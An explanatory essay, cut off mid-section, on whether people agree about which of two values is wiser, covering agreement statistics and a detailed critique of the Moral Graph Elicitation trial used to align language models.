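# Whether people agree on which of two values is wiser or more mature

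## What does it mean to judge one value wiser than another, and how is agreement measured?

When people say that someone has grown wiser, as they often do, they may mean mainly that she now chooses by something better, rather than that she knows more. For example, an adult choosing a career might start with "do what my parents wish" and later move to "weigh my parents' wishes with my own judgment". Both are values, meaning things a person treats as worth honouring for their own sake when choosing. Someone who says that her new value is wiser than her old one is making a wiser-than judgment.

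Psychologists who study wisdom and moral development have worked on related questions for decades. Whether people agree on which of two values is wiser has since become a practical question for AI developers, who train language models partly on human comparisons, in which a rater reads two answers and picks the one she prefers. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, instead asked Americans to judge which values were wiser, and assembled the answers into a network they call a moral graph. A preference may be a passing taste, while a judgment about wisdom seems like something a whole population could endorse. Whether people do agree in these judgments is an empirical question, but the answer depends on which judgment they make, what they make it about, and what counts as agreeing.

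### Four questions about one change of mind

A rater who hears about the career chooser might ask herself which value she prefers. People can prefer a value for any reason. A father, for example, may prefer that grown children do as their parents wish simply because he is a parent.

Someone can give family loyalty more weight than independence in life as a whole and still think that a woman facing a particular choice did well to consult her own judgment.

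Klingefjord and colleagues take their notion of a value from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who describes it as a criterion people use in choosing that is not merely instrumental. Someone who takes a job because the office is near a bus line has only an instrumental reason, whereas someone who takes it out of respect for her parents is honouring something. They define one value as wiser than another, for a given person and situation, if she no longer needs the old value in that situation once she has learned to choose by the new one. The new value may clarify what was important about the old one, as when someone choosing a career realises that obeying her parents was her way of showing gratitude and that she can show it in other ways. Or it may balance the old value against other important ones, as "weigh my parents' wishes with my own judgment" appears to do. A move from "do what my parents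 wish" to "seek adventure" would do neither. Klingefjord and colleagues call that a shift in focus, a decision that something fundamentally different is important, and they tried to keep such shifts out of their data.

The definition is useful, but it favors a value that includes the old one and adds to it. In the example, a man who believes that parents' wishes should settle the question will not agree that the new value preserves his own when it treats those wishes as one consideration among several. Raters may also use "wiser" differently from researchers. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee raters used the intended sense, only that the stories they showed them made it more likely.

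Calling weighing wishes the more mature value implies that people tend to arrive at it later, by growing up. Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning are a famous attempt to describe such an order. Researchers can check part of that claim by following people for years. But what comes later is not necessarily wiser. Some people in middle age become wearily cautious about careers in a way few would recommend to the young, and a nine-year-old sometimes sees what matters in a family quarrel before the adults do.

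A rater could, without contradicting herself, prefer obedience, rank family above independence, call the weighing wiser in this case, and consider both values fully mature. Any one of these judgments is therefore a poor guide to the others.

### Values, arguments, answers and persons

Studies also differ in what raters judge. Some present values, stated much like those above. Others present moral arguments, such as "I owe them obedience because they paid for my schooling" against "nobody can owe a whole working life". Others present answers to a problem, such as that the woman should join the family firm for a year and then decide. In much wisdom research, raters judge people, such as the grandmother whom everyone consults. *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* examines judgments of people, while *Awe and Wise Reasoning* compares how Chinese and American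 participants reasoned about conflicts.

Agreement about one of these does not establish agreement about another. Everyone in a village can agree that the grandmother is wise while being evenly divided over which value she would urge on the young woman. Two philosophers may agree about which argument is better made and both reject its conclusion. Two counsellors can both recommend a year in the family firm, one out of deference to the parents and the other as an experiment in self-knowledge.

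### Percentage agreement and chance

Suppose raters read about many pairs of values, including the career pair. For each pair, they say whether moving from the first value to the second makes a person wiser or less wise, or that they are unsure. On the career pair, 70% say wiser, 10% say less wise and 20% are unsure. How much do the raters agree?

If 70% of raters judge a value wiser, 10% judge it less wise and 20% are unsure, then 70% share the most common verdict, or 88% if the unsure are left out. Two raters picked at random give the same answer only 54% of the time: both say wiser with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, both say less wise with probability 0.01 and both are unsure with probability 0.04. If neither is unsure, they match 78% of the time. All four figures are accurate, and any of them could be reported as the level of agreement. With more than two raters, a researcher could also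 require that all of them, or only a majority, give the same answer. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) note in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* that the usual practice is to average over all pairs of raters, which gives 54% here.

Some matches are luck, however. Two people who answer at random will coincide now and then, and they will coincide often if both say "wiser" to nearly everything. Chance-corrected measures allow for this. The best known is kappa:

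κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Measuring agreement among several raters* describes the agreement score as the raters' agreement beyond chance, divided by the agreement beyond chance they would have reached if they had agreed perfectly. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Agreement scores that correct for chance depend on how chance is defined, and Vanbelle and colleagues explain the options as imaginary coin tosses. Each rater might toss a fair coin. Each might instead toss a coin weighted by how often that rater gives each answer, which gives Cohen's kappa. Or everyone might toss the same coin, weighted by the whole group's answers, which gives Scott's pi and, for larger groups, Fleiss's kappa. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same pooled rates with a small correction for sample size. In Vanbelle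 and colleagues' example, two obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal and agree on 17, or 85%. Given how often each says "abnormal", chance alone would produce 52% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is 0.69.

For the values, chance agreement is calculated from the answer rates pooled across all pairs. If every pair in the study draws the same split as the career pair, the pooled shares are also 70, 10 and 20%, chance agreement is 54%, and kappa is exactly 0. Kappa can be 0 even when raters are not guessing, because here knowing which pair a rater is judging does not help predict her answer. If half the pairs draw the reverse split, 10% wiser and 70% less wise, any two raters still match 54% of the time on each pair. But the pooled shares become 40, 40 and 20%, so chance agreement drops to 36% and kappa is 0.18/0.64, or about 0.28.

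| | Every pair splits 70/10/20 | Half the pairs split 10/70/20 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 54% | 54% |
| Pooled shares (wiser, less wise, unsure) | 70%, 10%, 20% | 40%, 40%, 20% |
| Chance agreement from pooled shares | 54% | 36% |
| Kappa with pooled shares | 0 | 0.28 |
| Kappa if all three answers are equally likely by chance | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The bottom row assumes that, by chance, each of the three answers is equally likely. It gives the same figure in both columns, so it doesn't show the difference that appears when chance is calculated from pooled rates.

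Kappa can also be low in real data when raters agree on most items. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, two raters matched on 90.4% of items. Each gave the label "agree" to 95% of items, so the agreement expected by chance was 90.5% and kappa was −0.011. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.894 on the same answers. AC1 isn't necessarily the true figure, because it can be positive even when raters answer independently, if they favor the same label (Menzner and Leidner, *Multi-Label Agreement*, 2026). Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to name their main coefficient in advance and report the raw agreement beside it.

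When kappa is near zero but a large majority of wiser-than judgments are "wiser", it may be that every move in the study was a gain that most people recognise, or that raters approve of any change presented as progress. No agreement coefficient can distinguish these explanations, but researchers can do so by showing some raters the move in reverse. A rater who thinks the career chooser grew wiser when she began to weigh her parents' wishes should not also think that a woman grew wiser when she stopped weighing them and simply obeyed.

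### One rater and the average of many

Vanbelle and colleagues distinguish agreement, which is how close ratings are, from reliability, which is how well ratings distinguish the things rated. Single-rater reliability is how well one person's scores predict another's. They show that kappa comes very close to single-rater reliability when there are two answer categories and a decent sample. With three categories the approximation is rougher, because unweighted kappa counts "wiser" against "unsure" as just as large a disagreement as "wiser" against "less wise". Scoring the answers +1, 0 and −1 would raise the single-rater reliability in the right-hand column of the table from 0.28 to 0.45, but the more cautious figure is enough to make the point.

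An average over many raters is more reliable than one rater, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the gain. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, states it for items, repeated tests or raters alike. If one rater has reliability ρ, the average of k raters has

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.28 and 25 raters, this is 7/7.72, or about 0.91. Two separate panels of 25 would score the pairs of values similarly, even though two individuals match on barely more than half of them. Majorities are just as stable. If the population splits 70/10/20 on the career pair, a panel of 25 drawn from it will have a majority for "wiser" about 98 times in 100.

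In *Better Together*, raters scored intelligence reports against a set of professional standards. The reliability of their averaged scores rose from 0.50 with two raters to 0.61 with three and 0.90 with fifteen. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula to the two-rater figure gives 0.88 for fifteen.

This holds only if the added raters resemble the existing ones in what they respond to and how much they err. Twenty-five members of one congregation will give a dependable estimate of what that congregation thinks about obeying one's parents, but not of what the next town thinks. A high reliability for the average also doesn't mean that individuals agree more closely. Ellis gives a parallel from testing. When half the questions measure one trait and half measure an unrelated one, the reliability coefficient rises from 0.35 with four questions to 0.80 with twenty, even though the questions are no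 more consistent with each other. A panel made up of two camps can produce the same effect.

### Chains of comparisons

Let A be "do what my parents wish", B "weigh my parents' wishes with my own judgment", and C "help my parents see the life I want, and decide with them". If people judge B wiser than A and C wiser than B, they should also judge C wiser than A. This property, called transitivity, means researchers need not ask about every pair. Klingefjord and colleagues rely on it when they rank values by passing votes along such chains. They acknowledge that it is an assumption, and they report one small cycle in their graph.

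Much other research turns pairwise choices into one scale. The standard tool, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each item a score such that the bigger the gap between two items' scores, the more often raters choose the higher one. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 such datasets and found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. One of their checks is to split the raters randomly into halves, fit a scale to each half, correlate the two scales, and repeat this many times. A high correlation shows that the group's scale is repeatable. However, the model puts the items on a single scale even if the raters' judgments don't fit one.

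A group's judgments can fail to fit a single ranking even when each member's do. Suppose one rater ranks three values C, B, A from wisest to least wise, another ranks them B, A, C, and a third ranks them A, C, B. Then B beats A by two votes to one, C beats B by two to one, and A beats C by two to one, so the group has no wisest value. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, applied to judgments of wisdom. A change of situation can produce a similar circle. Raters may judge deciding together wiser than private weighing when the parents are willing to talk, but less wise than plain obedience when the father is dying, so a fair test of transitivity has to keep the situation fixed.

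### Comparing one group with another

Suppose a questionnaire measures wisdom about family decisions and includes the item "asked her parents before deciding". In one country that may be a mark of wisdom, while in another it may be ordinary good manners, which unwise people also observe. Equal scores in the two countries would then mean different things. Measurement invariance is evidence that a questionnaire measures the same thing in different groups. *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) explains that the link between an item and the trait behind it must not depend on who is answering or when.

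Researchers test for measurement invariance in steps. They check that the same items measure the trait in each group, then that scores on each item rise with the trait at the same rate across groups (metric invariance), and then that people with the same amount of the trait give the item the same score whatever their group (scalar invariance). Comparing group averages requires scalar invariance. Van De Schoot and colleagues observe that strict forms rarely hold and that researchers often compare averages anyway.

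Wisdom research has this problem too. The study of twelve countries found only partial metric invariance. For example, attention to nature and divinity related differently to the socio-emotional dimension of wisdom in the Meitei sample from India and the isiZulu and Sepedi samples from South Africa than it did elsewhere. In *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, the Chinese participants scored higher than the Americans, but the researchers reached an acceptable fit only after they let the baselines of two items differ between the countries, and they interpreted the gap in averages cautiously. Judgments that one value is wiser than another have the same weakness, because raters may understand "wiser" differently. If it means prudent to one rater and dutiful to another, their disagreement over the career chooser is partly about what the word means, and any agreement between them could be an accident.

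### Whether the rater had a view at all

These measures all assume that a rater who ticks "wiser" is reporting a view they hold. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, challenge that assumption for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model on raters' judgments and then use its scores to train another model. An answer may reflect a stable view, a view the rater put together on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind, or no view at all, if the rater answered to be cooperative. Survey researchers have long studied the last possibility. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times often correlated only weakly.

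Ghafouri and colleagues drew their evidence from two datasets in which the same person had rated similar material more than once. In PRISM, where the paired items were nearly identical, 20% of the pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, 36% did, but the paired prompts were less alike, and in more than half of the pairs one prompt should count as more harmful than the other. Where the PluriHarms prompts differed only in wording, 29% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a reactor 100 for harm, and a rewording of it 0. The researchers then sorted 44 PRISM cases in which someone had changed their score for an identical exchange, and attributed 25 to the rater having no view and 14 to the rater constructing a view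 on the spot. Those shares apply only to unstable answers, because the 44 cases were selected for instability, and the sorting depends on the researchers' own judgment of what a person could plausibly have a view about.

The researchers attributed every unstable rating of generic content, such as a greeting, to the absence of any view, but they attributed most unstable ratings of value-laden content to constructed views. One person rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. Such a reply can seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. This matters for wiser-than judgments because a story about the career chooser that dwells on her parents' sacrifices may well draw a different verdict from one that dwells on the dull years in a law office.

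Constructed answers can still carry some information. Someone who sides with independent judgment in three out of four versions of a scenario has a weak leaning, and Ghafouri and colleagues grant that a model could reasonably learn from it. They doubt that carelessness alone explains the swings, because raters who pass attention checks show them too. Their claim that the inconsistency is biased in one direction looks weaker. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary, so the scale's upper limit may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores.

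For the career pair, a split of 70, 10 and 20% could come from a population in which 70% of people would say "wiser" every time, or from one in which each person says "wiser" seven times in ten, depending on mood and wording. Two raters match 54% of the time in either population, so a single round of answers cannot distinguish them. If the same people were asked again a month later, everyone in the first population would repeat their answer, compared with 54% in the second.

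## What happened when AI researchers asked people which value is wiser?

AI developers rarely ask people which of two values is wiser. The human comparisons used to train language models are mostly between answers. A rater may pick a reply because it reflects a wiser value or because it is shorter, and the data don't distinguish the two. Asking the public which value is wiser is still experimental, and most of what AI researchers know about these judgments comes from a single 2023 trial with 500 Americans.

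### Projects that ask something close

OpenAI's CoVal dataset (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) records some of the reasons behind people's preferences. The researchers recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each up to 20 invented prompts. For each prompt, participants ranked four possible answers, rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own criteria. For a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, for example, participants wanted the answer to draw on real trials, give both sides, and avoid hinting that poorer people are lazy.

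Such a rating measures how much a participant cares about a feature of an answer. The participant doesn't consider whether someone who moved from one criterion to another would have grown wiser. CoVal is still relevant to agreement more generally, because participants gave positive average ratings to some criteria that conflict with each other. For a prompt about polygyny in rural Senegal, they wanted the answer to leave out religious commentary and also to include the relevant Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues also published a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt, but they warn that it often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

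In a follow-up with 982 people, the researchers scored new answers against the criteria. Individuals chose the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of comparisons, while the scores matched the crowd's averaged ranking on about 75% of pairs. Individuals were harder to predict than their average, as expected from the Spearman–Brown formula.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym* to help AI systems learn from moral progress, and they asked no raters. They trained language models on text from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, nearly all of it in English. The models then answered thousands of questions about morality and worldview, which gave each century a profile of 19 numbers. The task about anticipating progress scores an algorithm by comparing its model's profile with these. For each century, the score is the best match with that century or any later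 one. A model that resembles the twenty-first century therefore gets full credit for every century, while one that resembles the thirteenth gets full credit only for the thirteenth.

This measure counts whatever comes later as progress. Most people would accept that for the abolition of slavery. For the woman choosing a career, it would mean that weighing her parents' wishes counts as progress over obeying them if later texts tend to favor it, whatever anyone thinks of the change.

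In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that comparisons between values should play a much larger role. They want AI systems and the institutions around them, such as companies, markets and governments, to serve what people value. To achieve this, they propose "thick models of value", which constrain what counts as a value and can record why it matters and how it relates to others. One version admits a value only if it demonstrably improves on another. The new value might repair an omission or cover more, as respect for the person one is talking to can explain when honesty should give way to tact. They say that a bare ranking of preferences makes the turn against slavery look like an arbitrary change of taste.

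In their comparison of approaches, Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. Their case study is Moral Graph Elicitation, the method from the 2023 trial. All three of the method's designers are among the core contributors to the paper, so it is not independent support for the method.

OpenAI (2023) funded the trial with one of ten grants to teams testing democratic ways of governing AI. The team later proposed, on the funding site Manifund, to spend four to six months producing a dataset, a fine-tuned model and a paper. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications*, a list of the team's projects, includes a large "synthetic" moral graph for fine-tuning an open model. If "synthetic" means that models supply the judgments, a larger graph will not add evidence about whether people agree.

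### From a slogan to a values card

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might put to ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. In the third, someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.

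A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider when it answers. People tend to reply with a rule or a slogan, so the chatbot followed up by asking what good the rule protects, or about a time when the participant had lived by it, or about someone she admires for doing so. These questions were meant to identify what she pays attention to when she chooses. Klingefjord and colleagues call these things attentional policies and keep only those a person regards as part of living well.

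The resulting list is called a values card. Three people who all value honesty can get three different cards, because one attends to the limits of her evidence, another to how a listener might misread her, and the third to whether the words feel true as she speaks them. About 97% of participants produced a card, and the median time for the whole process was 15 minutes.

One published transcript shows how much can change between a participant's first answer and the card that records her value. The participant began by writing that the girl should not have an abortion, because life is sacred to God and it would be murder. When the chatbot questioned her, she described a time when she had thought she was pregnant and would have ended the pregnancy, and how her faith had matured since. The chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", on which ChatGPT helps users keep to their religious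 beliefs. She accepted it for Christians, but objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone, but she still said no. It then asked whether the card suited her own dealings with ChatGPT, and she answered yes, but only with fellow Christians. The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, but the card does not include that restriction.

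Klingefjord and colleagues present this conversation as evidence that the interview can reach a value beneath a slogan, and to some extent it did. But the participant seems to have meant what she said about other faiths, and that disagreement disappeared before anyone voted. The chatbot's reassurance also fits poorly with the purpose of the exercise. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the team's 2023 report on the trial, states the goal as one model that works for people of every ideology and culture.

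Next, the software merged cards that GPT-4 judged to express the same value, leaving 85 values. Participants whose card matched an existing one rated how well the existing card fitted, and 95% felt that the merged value represented them well. Participants also saw a selection of six cards and marked those that seemed wise for their chosen question. They marked 38.2% of the cards that came from the same question and 38.3% of those from the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues infer that the values generalise to new situations. Another possible explanation is that many cards are worded so agreeably that they suit almost any conversation.

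### Discipline, curiosity and a story about astronomy

For the votes on which value was wiser, GPT-4 first grouped values that might be wiser or less wise versions of each other. It then wrote stories about people who had moved from one value to the other. Each participant read three of these stories, which the software chose for their similarity to the participant's own value.

One value card from the parenting question, "Inspiring Discipline", lists examples of discipline, role models, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement that disciplined action brings. Another, "Igniting Curiosity", lists moments when the user's eyes light up, signs of real curiosity, and openings to guide the user towards a passion. GPT-4 wrote the story in steps. It first named achievement and personal growth as what both values might really be about. It then described the change as clarifying that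 curiosity can drive growth more powerfully than discipline alone. Finally, it adapted the first card's items, so that strategies for instilling discipline became ways of guiding someone towards their passions.

The finished story is a short first-person account by a narrator who used to push through routines and often felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research, which the narrator didn't have to force. The narrator concludes that curiosity brings growth in a more enjoyable and lasting way. Participants read the story beside the two cards, for the context "when motivation is an issue", and said whether the narrator had become wiser. Enough said yes for the moral graph to include an arrow between the pair.

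That may partly be a judgment about discipline and curiosity. But in the story, the old value fails and the new one succeeds, and a reader who is told that discipline left someone exhausted will probably think the change did her good. The narrator also seems to be an adult whose hobby is stargazing, while the original question concerned a boy who will not do his homework. Someone can be pleased for her and still believe that a ten-year-old should finish his fractions before he pursues his interests. The titles may also have influenced raters. Klingefjord and colleagues said in a talk that a card's title and description are machine-generated and not very important, but raters still saw the words "Igniting Curiosity."

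Klingefjord and colleagues wrote the stories this way on purpose. Few people would apply their definition of "wiser" to two bare lists. A story shows the reasoning, so raters can learn from it before they vote, much as citizens do in a deliberative assembly. This is a reasonable defence of using stories, although in an assembly somebody usually speaks for the other side too.

As with the career chooser, the obvious check is to reverse the story. GPT-4 could easily describe someone who chased one enthusiasm after another, finished nothing, and then found that a dull daily routine let her complete a telescope. Neither the paper nor the 2023 report describes such a test. The report does call two rejected arrows "bidirectional", which might mean that raters saw stories in both directions for those pairs, or only that they disagreed about the direction.

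Klingefjord and colleagues knew that this was a weak point. They suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from users' conversations, and say that more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. Later experiments on persuasion by chatbots are relevant to that question. The Meaning Alignment Institute hopes that a superintelligent AI could one day propose new values for people to check in this way. One condition it sets is that the AI must not be able to produce reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary changes of value. Reversed stories would have tested whether GPT-4 met that condition.

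### How votes became arrows

The two accounts of the trial differ on what raters could answer. According to the paper, they could say yes, no or not sure. The 2023 report lists four options: the change increased wisdom, decreased it, involved an unrelated or parallel concern, or left the rater unsure. With only the paper's three options, a "no" could mean the rater thought the narrator became less wise or merely changed the subject.

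The rule for drawing an arrow differs too. In the paper, an arrow requires a majority of participants to agree that one value is wiser in a given context. The 2023 report describes two filters. The first removes an arrow if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way. The second removes it if the votes are too scattered across the four options. The measure of scatter is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

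where pᵢ is the share of votes for option i. With four options, H runs from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 2, when the votes split evenly. The report gives no threshold for either filter.

Its best-known figure comes from the first filter. Of 71 candidate arrows with enough votes to consider, the team dropped only 2 because raters disagreed about the direction. The figure leaves out everyone who answered "unrelated" or "unsure", so it doesn't show that raters were nearly unanimous. Three invented vote patterns show how much difference those missing answers can make.

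| Wiser / less wise / unrelated / unsure | Share saying "wiser" among those who chose a direction | Chance that two raters match | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 5 / 10 / 5% | 94% | 66% | 1.02 |
| 45 / 5 / 25 / 25% | 90% | 33% | 1.73 |
| 50 / 40 / 5 / 5% | 56% | 42% | 1.46 |

Only the bottom pattern would clearly count as a dispute about direction. Yet two raters give the same answer more often in that pattern than in the middle one, where most people do not say that the change made anyone wiser. The second filter may well have caught cases like the middle one, but the report does not give how many arrows the filter removed. The figure "2 of 71" therefore measures how often raters contradicted each other about direction, and overall agreement could be much lower.

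The paper says that participants "overwhelmingly converge" on the direction of the changes, which could describe many different vote splits. The splits themselves would show how much participants agreed. The team published its code with an export of the graph, but neither the paper nor the report gives the split for any arrow, or any chance-corrected measure of agreement.

The number of votes also puts some limit on what the splits could establish. With three stories each, 500 people cast about 1,500 votes. Even if all of those votes went to the 100 arrows in the final graph, each arrow would average only 15. When 11 of 15 raters call a change wiser, a 95% confidence interval for the share in the population runs from about 48% to 89%. The 71 candidates cannot yield 100 arrows, so the team presumably gathered more votes or changed its rules between the report and the paper. The paper also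 reports that the team omitted unresolved conflicts about 4% of the time, whereas 2 of 71 is just under 3%.

### Few cycles, few comparisons

The graph had one small cycle, and Klingefjord and colleagues ignored its arrows when ranking the values. They take the near-absence of cycles as a sign that the participants' judgments form a coherent whole, since one might expect more cycles if participants had judged at random.

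But the graph had few places where a cycle could form. The 85 values make 3,570 possible pairs, and 100 arrows cover less than 3% of them. Many of those pairs would make little sense, such as a value about parenting paired with one about a riot. If the values divide evenly among the three questions, though, there are still more than 1,100 pairs within questions, and the arrows cover fewer than a tenth of them. GPT-4 also chose which pairs raters saw, and apparently in which direction. If it applied a consistent standard of moral growth, the changes it proposed would mostly run one way, and raters who approved of nearly everything would then produce a graph with hardly any cycles.

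The same selection affects what a missing arrow means. For instance, the graph has no arrow between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. Klingefjord and colleagues explain that participants saw neither value as better, since each matters in its own way and moving between them would be a shift in focus. That explanation is sensible for this pair, but in general a missing arrow can mean either that raters considered the pair and found no order in it, or that GPT-4 never proposed the pair.

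### How a value wins

The team used PageRank, an algorithm designed for ranking web pages, to find the wisest values. Each value receives a small basic score and passes most of its total along its arrows to the values that raters judged wiser. A value scores well if many arrows lead to it, or if a few lead to it from other high-scoring values.

Suppose three values each have an arrow to B, and B has an arrow to C. Under the usual setting, a value passes on 85% of its score. If the basic score is 1, the first three values score 1 each, B scores 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55, and C scores 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 = 4.02. C scores highest with only one arrow pointing to it, although nobody has compared it with the first three values.

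The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, which set out the design before the trial, defends this with an example. Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Since Alice regards Betty as wise about the matter, it may be fair to count Alice as a supporter of Carla's value too. The post acknowledges a possible trade-off between legitimacy and wisdom, and proposes a setting for how far up such a chain to go. In this earlier design, participants would also judge directly whether another value was "more comprehensive", so that they could consider it alone. If "wiser" means more comprehensive in this sense, the chain holds up fairly well, because if Carla's value contains Betty's, it also contains whatever Betty's contains. The chain is less secure when each step is a judgment about a different story with a different narrator.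 Klingefjord and colleagues say only that transitivity seems to hold for at least one step.

The researchers hoped that PageRank would bring out expertise that a simple vote would miss, and they tested this on the abortion question. GPT-4 found 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of them, or about 13. As the team added more participants' votes, this value rose to the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in the ranking by direct votes. The result is encouraging, but it concerns only one value on one question. The other conversations yielded 19 more values, and the paper does not report how their rankings changed.

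### Republicans and Democrats

The finding that attracted most interest concerned Republicans and Democrats, who tended to bring somewhat different values to the chatbot. But the Meaning Alignment Institute reports many instances in which a Republican and a Democrat voted for different values and then both judged a third value wiser. It concludes that people seem to disagree about values largely because they confuse values with ideological commitments.

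The team's evidence for this comes from a search of the data for cases in which a Republican had voted for value A, a Democrat had voted for value B, and the two had judged C wiser than A and B "respectively". Read literally, the Republican compared C with A and the Democrat compared C with B. Both approve of C, but they need not have judged the same pair. The search also counts matches between individuals, and a sample with 200 people from each party contains 40,000 cross-party pairs, so some would match in this way even if the parties differed sharply on average.

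The arrows also don't show whether Democrats and Republicans agree, because the team pooled everyone's votes and gave no extra weight to agreement across parties. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans voted on a change, and 90% of the Democrats but 40% of the Republicans called it wiser, the pooled share would be 65%. If most of the other Republicans answered "unrelated" or "unsure", few votes would go the other way and the direction would look uncontested. To show that the parties agree, the team would need to report each party's split on each arrow.

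The cards describe what ChatGPT should do, so people were agreeing about a chatbot's behavior. The institute says that Republicans and Democrats kept their different views of abortion while coming to agree on the values a chatbot should use in responding to the girl. A Catholic and a secular liberal can both want a chatbot to help a frightened girl think clearly without telling her what to decide, while the Catholic expects something quite different from a priest or a sister. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They ask people which values they would use themselves, although the best values for a language model may differ from the best ones for a person, for example in therapy. Agreement about a chatbot's behavior may be all that its developer needs, but it is weaker evidence that people agree about which values are wiser to live by.

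I expect people to agree more easily on the politically mild parts of a question anyway, and some of the examples in the 2023 report are mild. Raters preferred helping a confused person engage with her confusion over helping her just follow her intuition, and putting her in touch with mentors over giving her a bulleted list of viewpoints.

### A fair position or a wiser value?

After the votes, participants saw their own value in the graph between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. Klingefjord and colleagues asked whether its position was fair, and 89% agreed that it was.

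An appendix to the same paper describes the result differently. It reports that the team asked people with a "less wise" value whether they endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, and that in 89% of cases they did. Endorsing a result is different from finding it fair, since the loser of an election can call the result fair and still think the voters chose badly. A participant may also have found her value's position fair because it ranked above something, because she trusted the procedure, or because complaining seemed rude after a pleasant fifteen minutes. Only the appendix's version would show people judging another value wiser than their own, which would be remarkable evidence if they really did so that often.

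The paper relies on the stronger version to argue that people could assess the moral reasoning of an AI more advanced than they are, since participants endorsed values wiser than their own after the fact. If participants endorsed only the fairness of a position, that argument loses most of its support.

In other survey answers, about 89% of participants felt well represented, 71% said that the process had clarified their thinking, and 75% gained respect for the other participants. Republicans endorsed the values they had submitted and voted for even more strongly than Democrats did, and Democrats gained more respect for others. The team also ran two comparison studies, each with 300 Americans, on Pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's statements. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every question the team considered relevant to legitimacy. Given these results, people would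 probably take part in such an exercise willingly. The institute points out that participants were judging only the process, since none of them had used a model trained on the graph. It expects satisfaction to fall once the graph has consequences that some people dislike.

### Conflicts the method leaves out

Klingefjord and colleagues give four reasons why a coherent graph is possible on a subject like abortion, though they don't claim that everybody agrees about everything. First, some conflicts disappear when the interview replaces a slogan with a value. Second, others disappear when two values turn out to suit different situations. Third, another value can resolve some real conflicts by balancing the original two, an idea they take from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Fourth, the graph omits any conflicts that remain.

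Each of these steps may be sensible for finding values that could guide a model, which was the purpose. Together they make the trial a poor measure of how much people disagree, because a disagreement appears in the results only if it gets through the interview, the merging of cards, GPT-4's choice of pairs and two filters. The Meaning Alignment Institute says openly that it designed the process to filter out questions about who should win and who should lose, and that this is acceptable if most problems have solutions that everyone can accept. There may be no such solution for abortion law, even if there is one for how to advise one girl.

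Klingefjord and colleagues expect conflicts of that kind to produce cycles in the graph, which their method cannot resolve. They would then hold a vote or give different groups different models. They also limit their findings to Americans, whom they chose because of cost, and say it is not yet known how the process would work in countries such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

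## Do people agree on who is wise and on which answers are wise?

Psychologists who study wisdom rarely ask people to compare two values. More often they ask people who is wise, or train judges to score answers to difficult problems. If people everywhere chose the same individuals as wise, and for the same reasons, agreement about values would be less surprising. But how far these studies support that conclusion depends on what people agree about and how much of their agreement came from the researchers.

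### Ten people facing a hard choice

The largest comparison of lay judgments is the 2024 study *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*. Rudnev and colleagues asked roughly 2,700 people how they and nine others would behave when making a difficult choice with no clear right or wrong answer. The nine were a scientist, a doctor, a teacher, a politician, a religious person, a fair person, and people aged 12, 45 and 75. Each had a local name and a one-line description, such as "Dr. Kim", a schoolteacher who taught 12-year-olds local history and literature.

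Each participant compared an assigned individual from the ten with each of the other nine, saying which of the two was more likely to do each of 19 things, such as think logically or care for others' feelings. This required up to 171 comparisons per participant. Participants then rated how wise, knowledgeable and understanding each individual was.

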